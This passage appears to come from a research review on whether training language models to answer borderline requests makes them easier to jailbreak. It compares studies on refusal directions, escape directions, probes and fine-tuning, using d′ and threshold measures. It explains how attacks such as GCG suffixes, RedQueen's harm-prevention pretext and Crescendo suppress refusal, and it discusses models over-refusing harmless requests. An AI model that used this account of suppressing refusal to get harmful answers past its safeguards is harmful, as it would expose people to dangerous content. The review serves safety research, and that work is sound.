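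So in this model, a developer could restore refusals by moving prompts back instead of moving the boundary. But jailbreak prompts contain a lot of text that plain harmful requests lack, and that text would separate the activations whether or not it caused the jailbreak. Gao and colleagues also did this analysis on only one model, which they chose partly because it was easy to jailbreak.

If all attacks crossed the boundary in the same way, a classifier trained to spot successful prompts from some attacks should also spot them from others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* with 10,800 jailbreak attempts, made by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts. They trained probes on the activations of five open models to predict which attempts would succeed. On attacks seen in training, the probes were over 80% accurate for three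 of the models and at least 70% accurate for the other two.

Kirch and colleagues then trained new probes with one of the ten most successful attacks left out, and tested them on that attack. Average accuracy ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe. It was often no better than guessing, except on Ministral-8B, where it was at least 74%. They conclude that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt.

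Poor accuracy on a new attack could also come from a misplaced cutoff between success and failure (the criterion, in signal detection terms). If the attack succeeds 90% of the time, a probe that ranks its prompts correctly could still misclassify most of them, even though the relevant feature is the same. A measure of ranking, such as the one Park and colleagues used, would distinguish a misplaced cutoff from a different feature. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that a universal feature may exist that their probes could not find.

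A second experiment in the same paper suggests that linear directions miss part of what controls refusal. Kirch and colleagues used probes to alter activations while the models ran, to try to make them refuse more. On plain harmful requests, the average compliance rate was 21% without intervention. Guidance from a linear probe lowered it to 15%, and guidance from a small neural network to 5%.

These results don't contradict those of Ball and colleagues, who tested only GCG suffixes. A direction that describes one family of attacks well can describe others poorly. For the margin argument, this means results from one attack can't show how answering more borderline requests would affect the others.

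### Recognising harm and refusing

One reason for several directions may be that models have separate signals for harmfulness and refusal, as the previous section described. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues in which some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the model still classified the request as harmful. *HARC* reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, with similar patterns in five model families. Where the two directions are nearly perpendicular, a prompt can suppress refusal while the harmfulness signal stays strong.

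A model may also carry a signal that a prompt is harmful but not use it to refuse. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a monitor that read this signal in a small Qwen model detected every harmful prompt under one type of attack, with no false alarms. However, strengthening the signal also made the model refuse many harmless prompts.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, looked for the same separation in models that had become less strict. They fine-tuned eight chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on harmless data, such as general instructions, code or mathematics problems, producing 138 new versions. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, complied with a request to plan a bank robbery after training on 1,600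 examples of ordinary instructions, but still refused after the same amount of training on mathematics.

Before the fine-tuning, Cao and colleagues had trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless requests at the last token of the request and at the last token before the model's answer. The second token belongs to the fixed text that marks the start of the assistant's turn. They then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned models and calculated how much of the original separation remained in each, measured by d′ between the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests.

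| | Refusal weakened | Refusal kept |
|---|---|---|
| Separation remaining at the end of the request | 103% | 101% |
| Separation remaining just before the answer | 38% | 87% |

These figures are medians. At the end of the request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, even in a model that complied with 92% of the harmful ones. Just before the answer, the representations of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless requests, which had stayed in place. The more compliance had risen, the less separation remained (rank correlation −0.87).

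At the point where the model begins its answer, d′ fell by more than half, whereas the threshold shift that the margin argument assumes would have left d′ unchanged. The effect on harmful requests was also uneven. On a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 is the original average for harmful ones, the harmful requests that the loosened models answered had fallen to 0.39, while those they still refused were at 0.62.

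Cao and colleagues also found that the probe's original score predicted poorly which requests the model would answer after fine-tuning. Given one request the model later answered and one it still refused, the score ranked the answered one as less harmful only 45% to 68% of the time, depending on the model, where chance is 50%. If fine-tuning had only moved a threshold on that score, the ranking would have been right every time. Most of the newly answered requests had not looked borderline, so a developer can't assume that only the harmful requests nearest the boundary beforehand are at risk.

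The study is limited as evidence about the margin argument because the fine-tuning data contained no borderline requests and the harmful test requests were plainly worded. The harmful and harmless requests also came from different collections, which made them easier to separate. On requests from other collections, the models with weakened refusal kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer, so the contrast remained but was smaller. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the drift caused the loss of refusals.

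The results for borderline requests suggest where models confuse them with harmful ones. The original probe, just before the answer, classified 47% to 83% of the prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset as harmful, depending on the model. The probe at the end of the request did so for only 1% to 6%. This second probe was cautious about classifying unfamiliar prompts as harmful and caught only 27% to 51% of those that were, but the difference is still large. If borderline and harmful requests mostly look alike just before the answer, lowering the tendency to refuse at that point would make models answer more of both. Training that made refusal depend more on the earlier signal could make them answer more borderline requests without answering more harmful ones.

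### Directions that change refusal but not the reading of harm

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, put this separation into mathematics. They treat a prompt as a point in the space of a model's input numbers, and ask how its behaviour changes as the point moves a little. Let g be the direction in which a small move increases the model's tendency to answer fastest. Let u, with length one, be the direction in which a small move changes the model's reading of the request as harmful. The refusal-escape direction is what remains of g after removing the part along u:

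R = g − (g · u)u

A small move along R makes the model more likely to answer without changing its estimate of how harmful the request is. If R were zero everywhere, refusal would depend only on that estimate, and disguising a request could get it answered only by changing the estimate. (Chen and colleagues allow several directions in place of u, and these can vary between prompts.)

In the earlier example with two numbers, x measured alarming wording, y measured harmful purpose, and the model refused when 2x + y > 5. The direction towards answering is g = (−2, −1). If the model's reading of harm is y, then u = (0, 1) and R = (−2, 0), so moving along R makes the wording less alarming without changing the purpose. The plain request for malware was at (4, 2), so with y fixed, x had to fall by 2.5 to reach the boundary.

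Raising the threshold to 8.5 leaves R unchanged but cuts the required fall to 0.75. Changing the rule to x + 2y > 5 shrinks R to (−1, 0) and raises the required fall to 3. Both changes let the model answer the Python question, so the margin argument depends on whether training on borderline requests leaves the escape direction as large as before.

Chen and colleagues prove that completely removing escape directions can conflict with usefulness. Their proof relies on real-analytic functions, which can be written as a power series near every point. If two such functions agree on an open part of a connected region, they agree on the whole region. Suppose that R can be zero for harmful prompts only if a function E_h describes the effect of the model's attention and feed-forward layers, and that good answers to benign prompts require a function E_b to describe that effect. If E_h and E_b differ,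 no setting of the model's parameters can meet both requirements exactly.

The result depends on several assumptions. The model's reading of harm must respond to small changes in only some directions. The harmful and benign prompts must lie in one connected region where all the relevant functions are analytic, which for some architectures means staying where the same internal switches are on. The theorem also assumes that the rest of the network stays fixed. Chen and colleagues call the trade-off conditional because they don't prove that E_h and E_b differ in any actual model, although they think a difference is very likely.

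The result is further limited because it only rules out meeting both requirements exactly. An analytic function can come very close to different targets in different places. A polynomial, for example, can stay within 0.001 of 0 for inputs between 0 and 1 and within 0.001 of 5 for inputs between 2 and 3. A model might therefore come close enough to both requirements for any practical purpose, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that partly suppressing escape directions may be sufficient. The theorem also does not involve how strict a model is, so it gives a reason to expect that some jailbreaks will always exist, but not that answering borderline requests produces more of them.

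The experiments covered five attacks on five models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, with 100 pairs of a refused harmful prompt and its successful jailbreak version for each combination of attack and model. The researchers tested points along a straight line in the input space from each harmful prompt to its jailbreak version. Many points within the first 5% of the line produced harmful answers. The points between the two prompts are mixtures of words that no user could type, so this is weaker evidence than it appears that harmful prompts lie close to the boundary.

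Chen and colleagues also found that movement along the escape direction accounted for nearly all of the change from refusing to answering. Their method made this result likely. For each pair of prompts, they assumed that the model represented harm along the single direction that most affected refusal at the original prompt, and they counted everything perpendicular to it as escape. In a space with many thousands of dimensions, almost any other movement would qualify. A more convincing test would measure the representation of harm separately and compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones, as they suggest for future work.

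### Which attacks a looser boundary should help

Whether a looser boundary helps an attack depends on why the attack fails. Suppose a model has two signals, A and B, and refuses if either is above 1. Borderline requests push only A above 1, so the developer's training raises A's threshold to 1.5 and leaves B's at 1.

| Prompt | A | B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline request | 1.3 | 0.2 | Refused | Answered |
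| Harmful request in plain wording | 3.0 | 3.0 | Refused | Refused |
| Jailbreak prompt, A slightly too high | 1.3 | 0.8 | Refused | Answered |
| Jailbreak prompt, B slightly too high | 0.5 | 1.3 | Refused | Refused |
| Jailbreak prompt, both low | 0.5 | 0.5 | Answered | Answered |

Only the jailbreak prompt in the third row benefits from the training. The prompt in the fourth row is just as close to being answered, but the training didn't change the signal that stops it. The third premise therefore requires that many jailbreak prompts not only fail narrowly but also fail because of the same signal that makes the model refuse borderline requests.

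GCG suffixes are the attacks most likely to meet this condition. They work mainly by pushing activations away from the refusal direction, and the weaker ones fail because they don't push far enough. If training on borderline requests makes a model less responsive along that direction, some of those weaker suffixes should begin to work. The same applies to other jailbreaks that suppress refusal but leave the signal for harm in place, provided the training makes the model less likely to refuse at the last step before the answer. Park and colleagues' results for LAA show how large the effect can be when a model's state changes in an attack's favor.

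A looser boundary should do little for attacks that already succeed, such as CodeAttack prompts that fall well within the benign region. It should also do little for attacks that leave the harmful region where there are no borderline requests, which Gao and colleagues' account allows. Role-play and code-based attacks could belong to either group, depending on the model and how the developer writes the training data. AutoDAN's unchanged success rate on Llama-2-7B suggests that the type of attack alone is not a reliable guide.

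Training a model to answer borderline requests could help or hinder an attack that hides the harm itself, if the disguise makes the request look less harmful but not enough to get an answer without that training. A model that learned to ignore alarming words would have one less reason to refuse the disguised request, while one that learned to look for the purpose behind those words might detect the harm despite the disguise. Both models could answer the same share of borderline requests, so a developer couldn't tell them apart by measuring over-refusal.

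## Training experiments on borderline compliance

Training a model to answer borderline requests might move its whole refusal boundary, as the second premise of the margin argument holds, or it might reshape the boundary only around those requests. To test this, researchers can train one version of a model with helpful answers to borderline requests and another without, then count how often each version refuses harmless requests and answers harmful ones. Discrimination (d′) will be the same in both versions if the boundary has only moved, but higher in the version trained on borderline requests if the boundary has been reshaped. Most of the experiments show both effects.

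### Borderline requests in the style of jailbreaks

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that already had safety training. They took 5,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts that hide harmful requests in role-play and invented scenarios, and had the model answer each one 64 times. The model never gave a harmful answer to 2,607 of the prompts and always gave one to 5. For the other 2,388, whether it gave a harmful answer depended partly on chance.

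These figures give some support to the third premise, that many jailbreak prompts lie just beyond the boundary. For nearly half the prompts, the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Just over half of those prompts got a harmful answer less than 10% of the time, so a slightly more permissive model could answer many of them more often.

Gupta and colleagues then trained the model on the 1,194 prompts that had produced the most harmful answers, pairing each with one of the model's own harmless replies. They trained a second version on the same prompts in the same order, but alternated them with borderline requests that looked like jailbreaks, each paired with a helpful answer. For two more versions, they used a random half of the 2,388 prompts instead of the half that had produced the most harmful answers. The table shows how the versions did on separate WildJailbreak prompts.

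| Training | Borderline requests refused | Attack success rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.4% | 11.5% | 1.96 | −0.22 |
| Hardest jailbreak prompts | 83.8% | 2.1% | 1.05 | −1.51 |
| Hardest jailbreak prompts and borderline requests | 49.0% | 5.1% | 1.66 | −0.81 |
| Random jailbreak prompts | 78.6% | 3.1% | 1.07 | −1.33 |
| Random jailbreak prompts and borderline requests | 30.0% | 7.9% | 1.94 | −0.44 |

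The last two columns are approximate because they count every non-harmful reply to a jailbreak prompt as a refusal, although some of those replies were probably harmless answers.

Adding borderline requests to the hardest prompts loosened the threshold, raising c by 0.7, and improved discrimination, raising d′ by 0.6. The attack success rate more than doubled, to 5.1%, but it would have risen to about 15% if d′ had stayed at 1.05 while refusals of borderline requests fell to 49.0%. Better discrimination therefore prevented roughly 10 points of the increase.

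Training on jailbreak prompts alone had cut the original model's d′ almost in half, and adding borderline requests restored only part of the loss. If the developer could have tightened the original model's threshold until it refused 49.0% of borderline requests, the formulas predict that its attack success rate would have been 2.7%, lower than the trained model's 5.1%. The version trained on random jailbreak prompts and borderline requests had an attack success rate of 7.9%, almost the same as the 7.6% the formulas predict for the original model with only a threshold shift.

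Gupta and colleagues found that training on the hardest prompts protected the model better than training on random ones, with attack success rates of 5.1% and 7.9%, respectively. But it also made the model stricter, and they describe the choice as a trade-off. When they repeated the experiment on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, d′ was about 1.4 with either set of prompts, so the choice of prompts there mainly changed the threshold.

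### Other test prompts

The training and test prompts both came from WildJailbreak, so the model may have learned to recognise harm only in prompts written in that style. Results on a second collection, WildGuardMix, suggest that this is part of the explanation. Adding borderline requests to the hardest jailbreak prompts in training lowered the refusal rate on WildGuardMix's borderline requests from 80.4% to 51.2% and raised attack success from 0.3% to 2.9%. The d′ barely changed, from 1.89 to 1.87, as expected if only the threshold had shifted. However, the first d′ could easily be off by several tenths, because a success rate of 0.3% is based on very few harmful answers.

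With random jailbreak prompts, d′ on WildGuardMix rose from 1.71 to 1.96. But the attack success rate was 4.4%, compared with 3.2% for the original model, even though the trained model refused twice as many borderline requests. Gupta and colleagues write that the mixed versions stayed well below the original model on all three safety tests, which isn't true of this result.

The third safety test, ClearHarm, consists of plainly harmful requests. The 8B model answered 0.1% of them after training on the hardest jailbreak prompts, whether or not the training also included the borderline requests. A developer who tested only with plainly harmful requests would have seen no loss of safety from adding the borderline ones, as the margin argument predicts.

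Training on everyday harmless prompts did not work as well as training on borderline ones. Gupta and colleagues trained a control version on ordinary requests paired with the model's own answers. It refused 32.4% of borderline requests, more than the original model did. It also answered slightly more jailbreak prompts (12.8%) and many more of the ClearHarm requests (6.8%, up from 1.1%). *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* similarly notes that a model trained with general harmless data can still refuse requests that resemble the harmful ones it trained on.

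### Pairs on the same subject

The borderline requests in that experiment shared a style with jailbreak prompts but not a subject. López-Ávila and colleagues used boundary pairs, two prompts on the same subject that differ in what they ask for. One pair concerns the Australian Border Force. The permitted prompt asks what role it played in the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one asks the model to argue that its enforcement of the policy was malicious and deserves condemnation. (The policy here forbids political persuasion, which many developers would allow.)

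One experiment trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on 32,405 refusals of political manipulation. One version was also trained on answers to 4,986 permitted prompts taken from prompt pairs, and both were tested on 1,539 new pairs.

| Training | Permitted prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 32.9% | 91.9% | 1.84 | −0.48 |
| Refusals and permitted prompts from pairs | 4.2% | 87.7% | 2.89 | 0.29 |

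If training had only shifted the refusal threshold, cutting over-refusal to 4.2% would have lowered refusal of harmful prompts to about 54%. Refusal of harmful prompts actually fell by only 4.2 points, and part of that drop may be noise. When López-Ávila and colleagues repeated some of their training runs with another random seed, refusal of harmful prompts differed by up to 3.1 points.

The effect on over-refusal was also limited to political requests. In a related experiment with longer training and some general harmless data, the pairs lowered over-refusal on the political test from 53.0% to 4.6% in Qwen3-8B, and from 82.0% to 28.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Refusals on XSTest, which covers many subjects, stayed at 13.2% in the first model and rose from 18.0% to 19.2% in the second. Unsafe answers on three general tests of harmfulness, including WildJailbreak,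 fell slightly in both models. If the training had raised a single refusal threshold for all requests, over-refusal on XSTest should have fallen and unsafe answers should have increased.

This is good evidence against a boundary that moves everywhere at once. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks because none of the harmful requests in the pairs were disguised, although some were deliberately mild and so probably had small margins. If the margin argument is right, the most damage should occur among disguised requests for political manipulation, which López-Ávila and colleagues didn't test.

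The training also differed from the usual remedy for over-refusal, which teaches a model to answer prompts it already refuses. For permitted prompts, this training penalised the model for drifting from the answers it would have given before it learned to refuse. Preserving compliance while adding refusals may be easier than restoring it afterwards.

A wider set of harmless examples had a less clear effect. López-Ávila and colleagues wrote 11,955 prompts with alarming wording, such as figures of speech and questions about fictional crimes, and found that training on them greatly reduced refusals on XSTest. The main text reports that unsafe answers also fell, but the caption of the corresponding figure reports that they rose from near zero.

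### Moving activations apart

Other methods try to control the boundary's shape directly. X-Boundary, the defence by Lu and colleagues described earlier, tries to make the model's activations for harmful exchanges perpendicular to what they were, so that the model can no longer continue those exchanges. It also tries to preserve the activations for ordinary conversations, existing refusals and helpful answers to borderline requests. A separation term is meant to make the activations for refusals perpendicular to those for borderline requests, so that pushing harmful prompts towards refusal doesn't push borderline ones the same way.

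Lu and colleagues tested these parts separately, and their experiment is one of the closest available tests of the second premise. They trained three models on harmful exchanges only, then added answers to borderline requests, and then added the separation term. ActorAttack, RedQueen and Crescendo are attacks that work towards a harmful answer over several turns.

| Model and training | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Over-refusal, XSTest | ActorAttack | RedQueen | Crescendo |
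|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, harmful only | 36.0% | 23.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% | 10% |
| with borderline requests | 11.7% | 14.0% | 15.0% | 0.5% | 10% |
| with separation term | 8.0% | 8.4% | 16.5% | 1.0% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmful only | 34.0% | 20.4% | 15.5% | 5.5% | 12% |
| with borderline requests | 6.3% | 18.0% | 15.5% | 7.0% | 16% |
| with separation term | 5.3% | 10.4% | 17.5% | 7.5% | 16% |
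| Mistral-7B, harmful only | 55.0% | 45.2% | 15.0% | 11.5% | 12% |
| with borderline requests | 12.7% | 35.6% | 13.5% | 30.0% | 14% |
| with separation term | 10.3% | 19.2% | 16.0% | 13.5% | 14% |

In most cases, adding borderline requests to the training data greatly reduced over-refusal and hardly changed how often attacks succeeded. The drop in over-refusal on OR-Bench exaggerates the benefit, because the training requests came from the same source as the test. The gains were smaller on XSTest, which uses handwritten prompts.

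The exception is RedQueen on Mistral-7B, where the success rate rose from 11.5% to 30.0%. RedQueen hides a harmful request behind a claim to be preventing harm. In one of its conversations, a priest who has heard a confession asks for details of a counterfeiting plan so that he can decide whether to report it. Training on sensitive questions with innocent purposes could plausibly make a model more receptive to such claims. The separation term brought the rate back down to 13.5% and reduced over-refusal further, so the model could answer borderline requests without most of the increase.

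The small side effects elsewhere also reflect careful tuning. Lu and colleagues chose the number of borderline examples separately for each model, settling on 500 for Llama, 200 for Mistral and 100 for Qwen. As they added examples, over-refusal generally fell and attack success tended to rise. Without the separation term, training with 500 borderline examples barely reduced attack success. A developer who adds borderline examples until users stop complaining about refusals could therefore end up with the trade-off that the margin argument describes.

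### Less weight on harmful examples near the boundary

The reweighting defence of Zhang and colleagues starts from their finding that over-refused and malicious prompts have similar activations. Like X-Boundary, it pushes the activations of harmful examples away from their original positions, but it pushes less hard on those that resemble over-refused prompts. If sᵢ is the cosine similarity between harmful example i and the average over-refused prompt, the example's weight within its training batch is

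wᵢ = exp(−sᵢ/T) / Σ exp(−sⱼ/T),

where T controls how uneven the weights are. With T = 1 and only two examples in the batch, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, the weights would be 0.31 and 0.69. A second change puts the beginning of a harmful answer before each training refusal, so that the model learns to refuse after seeing more context and not just on the first word.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with X-Boundary and circuit breaking, an earlier defence that also alters activations. Each attack figure below is an average over a range of single-turn attacks, and each over-refusal figure is an average over three tests. Because these averages combine such different prompts, the d′ values here are rougher than those above.

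| Model | Training | Attack success rate | Over-refusal | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 13.7% | 40.3% | 1.3 |
| | Circuit breaking | 7.5% | 45.2% | 1.6 |
| | X-Boundary | 11.3% | 41.8% | 1.4 |
| | Reweighting | 8.6% | 25.4% | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 46.1% | 13.5% | 1.2 |
| | Circuit breaking | 9.3% | 37.5% | 1.6 |
| | X-Boundary | 11.0% | 27.4% | 1.8 |
| | Reweighting | 12.2% | 21.0% | 2.0 |
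| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 18.1% | 15.1% | 1.9 |
| | Circuit breaking | 16.9% | 15.6% | 2.0 |
| | X-Boundary | 17.1% | 15.0% | 2.0 |
| | Reweighting | 17.1% | 14.8% | 2.0 |

On Llama-3-8B, reweighting reduced both kinds of error at once, which no threshold shift can do. The attack success rate fell from 13.8% to 6.9% for GCG and from 38.5% to 26.1% for CodeAttack, but rose slightly, from 14.6% to 17.4%, for requests written in base64, a way of encoding text. The Qwen results show little about any of the three methods, since none of them changed that model much.

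X-Boundary looks much weaker in Zhang and colleagues' tests than in its original ones, where it cut ActorAttack's success on Llama-3-8B by 42 points. But Zhang and colleagues used single-turn attacks, and Lu and colleagues designed X-Boundary for longer conversations.

The method gives less weight to harmful examples that resemble over-refused prompts, so it should leave the model weakest where the margin argument expects jailbreak prompts to be. Results on Mistral-7B show some sign of this. Reweighting alone lowered over-refusal on OR-Bench's hard subset from 50.0% to 30.4%, but harmful answers rose on two safety tests, from 11.3% to 26.3% on HarmBench and from 4.2% to 9.6% on WildGuardTest. The d′ hardly changed whichever safety test was used to calculate it, so reweighting had mostly moved the refusal boundary.

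The same step on Llama-3-8B lowered over-refusal on the hard subset from 74.7% to 54.6%. Harmful answers roughly doubled on WildGuardTest, from 6.4% to 12.9%, but fell on HarmBench, from 11.7% to 9.6%. Zhang and colleagues compare a model to a spring, and suggest that a very strict one like Llama can be loosened a little with less harm. They still conclude that it is hard to reject attacks at a high rate while keeping over-refusal low.

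### Refusal phrases and the mix of examples

Training can also reduce over-refusal without changing which harmful prompts a model learns from. *Refuse without Refusal* divides each training refusal into a stock phrase, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that", and a reason for refusing. The stock phrase is the same for every request, so a model can learn to produce it whenever a word like "shoot" appears, whereas a reason has to fit the request. Training on the reasons alone reduced false refusals, and the paper reports comparable safety and resistance to jailbreaks.

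If that holds up, it undermines the link between over-refusal and safety, because the model stops refusing harmless questions without being trained on compliant answers to them. But "comparable" can still include a small loss. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, a rise of only 3 points more than doubled the success rate.

Li and colleagues instead changed how examples are selected, building a feature-guided data set of 1,200 harmful prompts and 1,200 borderline ones. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, to find harmful prompts that together activated as many safety-related features as possible. For the borderline prompts, they had a language model rewrite existing prompts until a safety classifier flagged them, and a second copy of the same model checked that they were still harmless.

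The researchers started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that could follow instructions but had no safety training, and trained it either on this mixture or on the same number of examples of only one type.

| Training examples | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 harmful | 2.1% | 56.5% | 1.87 |
| 1,200 harmful and 1,200 borderline | 4.4% | 27.7% | 2.30 |
| 2,400 borderline | 27.4% | 18.1% | 1.51 |

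Models trained on the mixture distinguish harmful from harmless requests better than models trained on either type alone. Loosening the first model's threshold until over-refusal fell to 27.7% would have produced about 10% unsafe answers, more than twice the actual figure. Li and colleagues observed that models trained on the mixture often decline only the dangerous part of a request and answer the rest, for harmful and harmless prompts alike. Partial answers are an alternative to full refusal and full compliance that the simple picture of a boundary leaves out.

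Those averages combine plain requests with jailbreak prompts, and results can differ between the two. For a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, Li and colleagues also report results after training on 2,400 random harmful prompts from the collection that supplied the mixture's harmful half. Over-refusal was 35.4% with the random prompts and 15.9% with the mixture. On the jailbreak prompts in one test, S-Eval, unsafe answers were 13.4% with the random prompts and 26.2% with the mixture, mostly because of a threshold shift, since d′ rose only from 1.5 to 1.6. On the jailbreak prompts in another test, SALAD-Bench, the rates were 6.8% and 8.0%, and d′ rose from 1.9 to 2.4. Training on the mixture therefore looks like a clear improvement on SALAD-Bench's jailbreak prompts, but on S-Eval's it looks like a loosening that let through many more unsafe answers.

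Borderline examples could make a model harder to jailbreak if they taught it to judge what the user is asking for. *FalseReject* reports such an effect in Qwen2.5-7B. None of the experiments described here shows it clearly, because they all compare ways of adding refusals to a model. None of them takes a finished chat model and trains it only to answer the borderline requests it had been refusing, which is the situation the margin argument is about.

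### Fixed attacks and new ones

Another weakness of nearly all these results is that they rely on existing jailbreak prompts, which can reveal only the static effect of a looser boundary. To detect the adaptive effect, which makes new attacks easier to write, researchers have to search for jailbreaks again on the retrained model.

| Study | Harmful test prompts | Do the attacks respond to the retrained model? |
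|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Jailbreak prompts and plain requests from existing collections | No |
| López-Ávila and colleagues | Plain requests, and general tests that include existing jailbreak prompts | No |
| Lu and colleagues: ActorAttack and RedQueen | Prewritten questions and templates | No |
| Lu and colleagues: Crescendo | Conversations led by an attacking model | Yes, within each conversation |
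| Zhang and colleagues | Existing collections, and attacks including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR | Not stated |
| Li and colleagues | Jailbreak prompts and plain requests from existing tests | No |

Zhang and colleagues describe their GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR attacks but don't say which model the prompts were written for. Their results include the adaptive effect if they ran the searches separately on each retrained model, but show only the static effect if they generated the prompts once on the original model and reused them.

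Suppose that attackers who tailor their prompts to a model can lower a request's harm score by one unit more than the prompts in WildJailbreak do. Under the worked model, the attack success rate would then be 15% for the version of Llama-3-8B that Gupta and colleagues trained on the hardest jailbreak prompts, and 26% for the version also trained on borderline requests. That gap of 11 points compares with 3 points in Gupta and colleagues' results. The original model's rate would be 42%.

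Testing with fixed prompts can also overstate how well a defence tells harmful requests from harmless ones. Lu and colleagues trained on conversations from the method behind ActorAttack and then tested with ActorAttack, so their models had already seen that kind of attack. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) partly avoids this problem by testing with both jailbreaks the model saw in training and ones it didn't. Unseen jailbreaks show whether a defence works beyond the attacks it was trained on, but they don't measure how much easier a retrained model is to attack for someone who can experiment with it.

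Crescendo is the only clear case of an adaptive attack. Its attacking model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, reads each reply and adjusts its next question, moving gradually from a harmless topic to a harmful one. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, adding borderline requests to the training left Crescendo's success rate unchanged on Llama-3-8B and raised it from 12% to 16% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 12% to 14% on Mistral-7B. Every Crescendo result is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 conversations per model. If so, successes across the three models rose from 17 to 20 out of 150.

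A difference that small could easily be due to chance. With 150 conversations on each side, the true change could be from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 9. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also a much weaker attacker than the models available in 2026, and because it started each conversation afresh, it couldn't use earlier failures to improve its attacks.

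## Refusal rates and jailbreak resistance in existing models

If loosening a refusal boundary lets jailbreak prompts through, we might expect models that over-refuse less to be easier to jailbreak. Among open models, those that refuse fewer harmless requests tend to answer more plainly worded harmful ones. There is much less evidence on jailbreak prompts, and some recent commercial models have improved on both measures. But existing models differ in many ways, so neither pattern shows what would happen if a developer loosened the refusal boundary of any one model.

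### Comparisons between models

Justin Cui and colleagues found in 2024 that safer models tend to refuse more harmless requests. The blank-image study by Zhang and colleagues later used requests from their collection, OR-Bench, to test 17 open vision-language models (models that accept images as well as text). Five of these were tested with their reasoning mode both on and off, making 22 settings in all. Before adding any images, the researchers gave each model 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones. The rank correlation between the two refusal rates is 0.80, so models that refused more harmless requests usually refused more harmful ones too.

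Individual models can depart a long way from this pattern, as these five show (with reasoning mode off where there is one):

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 3.6% | 48.2% | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5% | 76.9% | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 31.5% | 95.4% | 2.2 | −0.6 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 63.5% | 90.1% | 0.9 | −0.8 |
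| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.4% | 99.2% | 1.3 | −1.8 |

InternVL refused half as many harmless requests as Muse Glimmer and still refused more harmful ones. Pixtral and Gemma refused harmless requests about equally often, but Pixtral answered more than twice as many harmful ones. The correlation is also less secure than 22 settings would suggest, because nine of them are Qwen models.

The harmful requests in this comparison were all plainly worded. In *Strong but Brittle*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) disguised harmful requests as the kind of harmless request that models learn to answer when developers reduce over-refusal, and the disguise worked on several models. This suggests that training models to over-refuse less can give attackers an opening, but not that models that over-refuse less are generally easier to jailbreak.

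The five models with a reasoning mode allow a better comparison, because each has the same weights with reasoning on or off. Switching reasoning on made all five refuse fewer borderline requests and fewer jailbreak prompts.

| Model | Harmless refused, off → on | Harmful refused, off → on | d′, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 19.9% → 12.9% | 79.8% → 77.1% | 1.7 → 1.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 31.5% → 3.5% | 95.4% → 76.8% | 2.2 → 2.5 |
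| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 43.6% → 22.9% | 93.9% → 90.7% | 1.7 → 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.4% → 57.6% | 99.2% → 95.8% | 1.3 → 1.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 81.4% → 40.9% | 98.6% → 92.7% | 1.3 → 1.7 |

The threshold loosened and discrimination improved in every model. For Qwen3.8-27B, a threshold shift alone would have raised the share of harmful requests answered from 1.4% to about 14%. The share rose to 7.3%, so better discrimination prevented roughly half of the increase expected from the threshold shift. Most of the training experiments in the previous section showed a similar mixture of the two changes.

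### Moving the threshold without retraining

Gupta and Tanwisuth asked how much a model's refusal behaviour depends on its system prompt. They chose eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing, or asking for clarification, and wrote three prompts for each. One was vague, one was explicit, and one was explicit with a default action for uncertain cases. They gave 13 models the same requests under every prompt and calculated d′ and c each time.

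Their main statistic is partial eta squared, the share of the variation in a result that one factor accounts for, after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

| Factor | Effect on discrimination (d′) | Effect on threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | .914 | .942 |
| Priority in the system prompt | .080 | .286 |
| How explicit the prompt is | .014 | .188 |

System prompts moved the threshold much more than they changed discrimination. All 13 models were stricter when the prompt prioritized refusing (average threshold c of 0.30) than when it prioritized answering (0.55). At the average discrimination (d′ of about 2.4), moving from the first kind of prompt to the second lowers refusals of safe requests from about 7% to 4% and raises the share of unsafe requests answered from about 19% to 26%. The change is modest, but the unsafe requests were plain ones, and the effect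 on jailbreaks could be larger. The personality prompts Park and colleagues tested had no effect on plain harmful requests but made some jailbreak attacks far more successful.

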